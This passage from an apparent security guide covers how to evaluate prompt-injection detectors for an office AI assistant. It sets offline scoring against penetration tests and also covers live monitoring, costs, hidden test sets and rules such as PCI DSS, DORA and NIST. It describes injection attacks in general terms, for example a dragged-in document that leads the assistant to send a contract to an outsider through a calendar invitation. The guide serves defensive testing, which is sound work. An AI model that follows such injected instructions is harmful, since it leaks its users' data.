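The first claim needs a limit on the acceptable loss because a small test can easily miss a real decline. Suppose the old detector catches 350 of 500 attacks and the new one catches 347, with 15 caught only by the old version and 12 only by the new. The new version's detection rate is 0.6 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher. A team that had decided to tolerate a loss of up to 3 points can release it, but a team with a limit of 2 points needs more cases.

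### Six common decisions

#### Buying a detector

A buyer should compare detectors offline, on the assistant's own tool outputs. Comparing them through an engagement would mean running it twice, and the testers would attack the second detector with everything they had learned from the first.

Rankings by false-positive rate carried over between Liu's two agent benchmarks much better than rankings by detection rate. A buyer can therefore shortlist detectors using published false-positive rates on tool outputs, but has to measure detection directly. Four detectors flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs and caught more than half the attacks on each benchmark: Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2.

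Before rejecting a detector for its false alarms, the buyer can try sending it cleaner text, which takes almost no effort. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. PIGuard still wasn't a good choice, since it caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Static scores don't show how well a detector catches injections when an attacker keeps rewriting them. Before the company signs a contract, a tester can spend a day attacking each of the last two candidate detectors, with the same number of attempts at each.

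#### A weekly model update

The right test depends on which model has changed. If the supplier updates the detector, the team reruns its stored cases offline and compares the two versions. If the provider updates the assistant's language model, the detector's score on those cases will stay the same, but the assistant may start obeying injections that it used to ignore. The team then has to run stored attacks through the whole assistant and count how many succeed.

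A company updating a detector should compare the old and new versions at the false-positive rate it can tolerate in production. Liu tried giving Sheltron the user's request along with each tool output, a use that its documentation doesn't describe. On AgentDojo, the chance that Sheltron scored a random attack above a random harmless output rose from 86% to 91%. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of attacks it caught fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, so a team that tracked only the first number would have approved a change that made the detector much worse in use.

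Weekly comparisons can also miss a slow decline. If each update lowers the detector's score by half a point, every update passes a 3-point limit, but after 12 updates the score has fallen by 6 points. To catch this, the team should compare each version with a fixed one, such as the version at launch, as well as with last week's.

Frequent testing produces false alarms too. If none of 52 weekly updates makes the detector better or worse overall, a significance test at the 5% level will still show a difference in about two or three of them. One bad week is a reason to run more cases before blaming the supplier.

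#### A first launch

A first launch needs both tests. In *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (updated 2024), the UK government tells its digital teams to have a third party test a service before it enters public beta or uses real user data, but warns them not to rely solely on third parties.

Even a pilot with 20 employees lets the assistant read 20 real mailboxes, so the engagement should come before the pilot, not just before the company-wide launch. If the company can't wait, it can run the pilot without the tools that send or share anything. This removes all four ways the testers found to get data out in the earlier example, though an injection could still put false information in a summary.

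#### A new data source

Suppose the company connects the assistant to its customer support tickets, which anyone can write. The team should first score the detector on harmless tickets. False-positive rates can change greatly with the format of the text, so a rate measured on emails is a poor predictor of the rate on tickets. In Liu's study, Prismor flagged 6.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo but 46.2% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on τ-bench.

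Next, the team checks that the software sends tickets to the detector and acts on its verdict. Testers can then attack the new route, which adds four combinations of a way in and a way out to the previous 36. Two people can try each new combination ten times in a day or two. If only employees can write to the new source, the company can reasonably put off these attacks until the next full engagement.

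#### A suspected breach

After a suspected breach, the security team should suspend the assistant's account, preserve the logs and find out what left the company before running either test. An engagement then would add the testers' own injections to the same logs. Once the team has contained the breach, testers can reproduce the attack on a copy of the system.

The team can search old traffic for injections the detector missed by lowering its threshold to the looser setting described earlier, which has an 80% true-positive rate and a 2% false-positive rate. Over thirty days of traffic, or 300,000 tool outputs, this would find about 30 more injections but also raise roughly 3,000 more false alarms. Reviewing these alerts at two minutes each would take about 100 hours. Searching for text that resembles the known injection, or for other messages to the attacker's address, is much quicker.

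#### A customer who wants independent assurance

A customer who asks for independent assurance wants evidence from someone with no stake in the result. NIST describes independent penetration testers as free from perceived or actual conflicts of interest in the development, operation or management of the target. A score the company computed on cases it chose doesn't meet that standard, even if it is accurate.

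The usual answer is a report from outside testers. The company can share a summary with the scope, dates, effort and status of each fix, and withhold the text of any injection that might still work.

The customer can also make an offline score more independent by supplying the test cases. It might send 200 harmless documents and 100 injections that the company has never seen, and ask for every verdict from a named version of the detector. The score would show how well the detector works on the customer's own kind of document, which a general penetration test may not cover.

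### When neither test is enough

Only live monitoring can show what is happening now, such as how many real injections arrive each day or whether attackers have started using a new trick.

Under NIST's continuous monitoring control, CA-7, organisations choose what to measure and how often, then act on the results. For the assistant, useful measures include the number of flags from each source, of blocked tasks and of messages to new outside addresses. The detector raises about 107 flags a day. If flags were independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 20 of that, so 140 in one day would be worth investigating. Real flags tend to cluster, so the team should set its alert level from several weeks of its own counts.

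Counting flags reveals only the attacks that the detector catches, so the team also needs to monitor outgoing messages. It can put fake contracts in the live folder and raise an alarm if one of their reference numbers appears in a message. Employees have no reason to send these files, so false alarms should be rare. But an attacker who takes a single real contract won't set off the alarm, so this works best against someone who copies the whole folder.

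The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Its examples of monitoring after release include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and watching public forums for patterns of use. The owner of an office assistant can copy the cheaper ones, for example by adding a button for employees to report strange replies.

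Monitoring can't replace the tests before launch, because it detects a leak only once the leak has begun.

### What the tests cost

According to UK government guidance, in-house testing is cheaper than hiring a third party and easier to do regularly. Prices for outside tests depend heavily on scope, so all prices in this comparison are illustrative. They are based on £1,200 a day for an outside tester and £500 a day for a member of the company's own staff.

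| | Ten-day test by two people | Nightly run of 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparation** | 8 staff days (£4,000) | 15 staff days to collect and label cases (£7,500) |
| **Running** | 20 tester-days (£24,000) | £2 a night for a hosted detector (£730 a year) |
| **Afterwards** | 2 tester-days for a retest (£2,400) | 2 staff days a month to update the cases (£12,000 a year) |
| **Total for the first year** | £30,400 | £20,230 |
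| **Wait for a result** | About seven weeks, including four to agree on the scope and get permissions | Until the next morning |

On these figures, the totals are fairly close, because people have to build and maintain the evaluation dataset. But one more nightly run costs £2, while another engagement costs most of £30,000 and takes several weeks. A team that saves the £12,000 on upkeep will still get a score every morning, but it will increasingly measure how the control performs on last year's traffic.

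Running 2,000 stored attacks through the whole assistant falls between the two. At two minutes each, the run would take 67 hours on one copy of the assistant, or about 7 hours on ten. If each attempt cost 5p, one run would cost £100, which adds up to £36,500 a year if run nightly or £5,200 if run weekly. Most companies would therefore probably run it weekly and whenever the model changes.

### A year in order

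The schedule below is for an assistant that launches in April.

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| **January** | Record harmless outputs, collect attacks, set some cases aside and score the candidate detectors |
| **February** | Choose a detector and threshold, check every route to it, and agree on the scope with the testers |
| **March** | Run the ten-day engagement on a copy, fix the findings and retest |
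| **April** | Start the pilot and live monitoring, turn the findings into test cases, then launch |
| **At every change** | Score the detector, and run stored attacks through the assistant if its model, prompt or tools changed |
| **Every three months** | Score the cases set aside in January and replace some of them |
| **July** | Score the detector on support tickets and test the new route before connecting it |
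| **The following February** | Bring in a different testing company |

Scoring comes first because it finds simple faults cheaply. Suppose a conversion bug turns every PDF into blank text before the detector receives it. A £2 scoring run would reveal this, because the detector would miss every attack in a PDF. If two testers spent two days finding the same bug, the company would pay £4,800 and the testers would have less time for attacks that need a person.

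UKHSA advises its own teams to run automated penetration-testing tools on every new build, in addition to tests by independent people. It also suggests including penetration tests in incident-response exercises. The second engagement is a better time for this than the first, because before launch the security team has no routine for handling the assistant's alarms.

The new testers should work without the first company's report, and they may also find an old weakness that has come back.

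#### Findings as test cases

A single finding can produce several test cases. In the earlier example, a document that an employee dragged into the chat made the assistant attach a contract to a calendar invitation for an outsider. The team can turn this into:

- the text of the document, in the format in which the detector will receive it, labelled as an attack;
- an ordinary document that mentions a calendar invitation, labelled as harmless, in case the detector learns to flag every mention of one;
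- a case for the permission rule, in which an unconfirmed invitation with an attachment goes to an outside guest and the rule has to block it;
- a text that the detector always flags, dragged into the chat, to check that it never reaches the model;
- the original attack on the whole assistant, repeated after each change.

Only the first two belong in the detector's score. The third and fourth should pass every time, so one failure should stop a release. Findings about people don't fit into a dataset. If a tester phoned an employee and got her to open the document, the company can change its training or procedures and have the next red team try again.

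### Why some cases stay hidden from developers

A score can rise without any improvement in security, and adding attacks that the detector misses can lower the score even though the detector hasn't changed. Suppose the detector catches 350 of 500 attacks, or 70%. Testers find ten wordings that get past it, and the team writes ten variations on each and adds all 100 to the test set. The detector misses every one, so its score falls to 350 of 600, or 58%.

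The supplier then trains the detector on the 100 new cases, and it catches 95 of them. The score rises to 445 of 600, or 74%, and someone who looks only at the latest figures sees a gain of 16 points. But if new testers write 100 injections of their own, and the old version catches 40 and the new one 41, the detector is hardly any better against an attacker who writes his own text.

Liu's audit of PIGuard suggests this can happen in practice, since training PIGuard on the text of attacks didn't help it find those attacks in a different kind of input. The company should report the original 500 cases and the 100 additions separately, and give the test set a new version number whenever it changes.

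Someone outside the development team should also hold back some test cases. All variations on one attack should be either hidden from the developers or shared with them, because a developer who has seen nine of them can easily guess the tenth. The developers should get only the total score on the hidden cases, and only every few months, so that they don't slowly tune the detector to those cases too.

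The company should tell developers about every weakness, because they can't fix one they don't know about, and hide only some of the wordings that exploit it. For example, it can tell them that dragged-in files avoid the detector and show them half of the wordings that worked, while keeping the other half hidden. If developers need every wording to fix a serious flaw, they should get them all, and a tester can write new ones for the hidden set.

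With a hosted detector, the supplier receives every hidden case that the company sends. To address a similar problem with AI models, developers who sign the EU code agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of independent external evaluators' tests without permission, and not to store or analyse them in ways that undermine the evaluation. A company can ask its detector's supplier for the same terms. If the supplier refuses, each hidden case is best used only once.

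A growing gap between a detector's scores on visible and hidden test cases is a sign that developers have tuned it to the cases they can see. If it catches 88% of the visible cases and 71% of comparable hidden ones, 71% is the better estimate of how it will do on new attacks.

### When the results conflict

Suppose the detector scores 90% offline, but testers use an injection to send a contract outside the company. The team should first try to reproduce the attack on the version the testers attacked. If the attack no longer works, the reason may be a change in the model, prompt or settings, or chance if the attack only worked occasionally.

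Once the attack works again, the team runs the detector offline on the exact text the model received. Comparing the detector's verdict with the live log shows what to correct.

| What the team finds | What failed | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The live detector never received the text | Its placement | Send that route through the detector |
| The live detector flagged the text, but the model read it anyway | The software around the detector | Make the software wait for the verdict and act on it |
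| The detector flags the text offline but passed it live | The match between the test and production | Use the same version, threshold and text preparation in both, then score again |
| The detector passes the text in both, and the test set has few attacks like it | The dataset | Add such attacks and report the new score, even if it is lower |
| The detector passes the text in both, and the test set has many attacks like it | The detector, at about the rate already measured | Improve the detector or add another control |

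The results in the last row are consistent. A detector that catches 90% of attacks misses one in ten, and the testers found one of those. A rule that blocks unconfirmed messages to outsiders would probably help more than another round of training.

NIST notes that when an organisation monitors several controls as a group, it may need a root-cause analysis to find the one that failed. It also warns that one control can interfere with another. For example, encrypting internal network traffic can make monitoring harder. Similarly, if an employee gives the assistant the password for a protected attachment, the assistant can read the document, but the detector may receive only the encrypted file.

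The results can also conflict in the opposite way, when the detector scores poorly but the testers' attacks then all fail. Repeating the best of those attacks with the detector off will show whether something else stopped them. If a single permission rule stopped them all, the poor score may be tolerable for now, but the assistant depends heavily on that rule, and adding a tool that the rule doesn't cover could leave the assistant exposed.

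### What the rules require

Some companies must test. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that handle card payments, usually through their contracts. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to financial companies and has separate rules for general testing and for threat-led penetration tests. NIST's CA-8 applies mainly to US government systems and to organisations that adopt NIST's controls. The EU code applies to AI developers that sign it.

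| Rule | Who tests | How often | Would an offline score satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PCI DSS** | A qualified person, inside or outside the company, who is organisationally independent | Every 12 months and after any significant change | No |
| **DORA, general testing** | An independent party, inside or outside the company | At least yearly for systems that support critical or important functions | Not alone, but it could be one of several tests |
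| **DORA, threat-led tests** | Specialists who meet set criteria | At least every three years for companies that regulators select, unless the regulator changes the interval | No |
| **NIST CA-8** | People with demonstrable skill | As often as the organisation decides | No, but it helps with other NIST controls |
| **EU code** | The developer and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators | In each full risk assessment of a model | Only in part |

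#### PCI DSS

The testing duties come from version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* and *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* are unofficial copies of the two main requirements. Both explicitly require penetration testing, so a company can't substitute a detector's score. According to Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)*, a vendor's guide, companies must also fix exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to verify each fix.

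These requirements matter for the office assistant only if it could affect the systems that hold card data. Many companies isolate those systems from the rest of their network. Service providers that do so must test the isolation at least every six months and after any change to it, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*. An assistant that can read both ordinary email and the card systems could create a path between them, so connecting it is a good reason to test the isolation again.

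#### DORA

DORA's general rules require "appropriate tests", such as vulnerability scans, source code reviews, scenario-based tests, performance testing and penetration testing. The list is open-ended, so an offline score could plausibly count as one test among several, although this is an interpretation of the text and not a regulator's ruling. The engineers who tune the detector shouldn't run the evaluation, because DORA requires testers to be independent and companies to avoid conflicts of interest when they use their own staff.

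*DORA*, from Austria's financial regulator (FMA), also lists larger changes, upgrades and incidents as reasons to test. An assistant that handles payment instructions probably supports a critical or important function, but one that only drafts internal replies may not.

Threat-led tests are much more demanding and take place on live systems. Companies can use the TIBER-EU framework for them. A company that uses its own testers must use outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks, which DORA calls significant, must always use outside testers.

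According to the recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes about four weeks, and the attack should last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the small control team that knows about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so that they can test the later stages of the attack.

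The ten-day test of the assistant wouldn't satisfy this rule either, because the Commission expects a threat-led test to cover an attack on the whole company, not just one system.

#### NIST CA-8

Under CA-8, NIST's control for penetration testing, each organisation decides which systems to test and how often. A risk assessment guides how independent the testers should be. But a script that runs stored cases against one detector doesn't meet NIST's definition of a penetration test, which calls for skilled testers who act as an adversary would.

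Offline scores fit better under two other NIST controls. CA-7 calls for ongoing assessments of whether controls work. An enhancement to CM-3, the control on system changes, requires organisations to test and document each change before they finalise it. A nightly run with saved results would be good evidence for both, but only for the detector.

#### The EU code of practice

The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Benchmarks and red-teaming are among its accepted evaluation methods, but evaluations must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Developers that rely on safeguards such as input or output filters must test them under adversarial pressure, for example with jailbreaks. A static score for a filter is therefore useful evidence but not enough on its own.

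Evaluators also need adequate time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, twice as long as the test of the office assistant. The code requires outside evaluators unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model.

Offline scores matter more in that last exception, which can excuse a developer from an outside evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

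The company that runs the office assistant only uses a model that someone else developed, so it has no duties under this chapter. It can still ask the developer whether outside evaluators attacked the safeguards and which version they tested.
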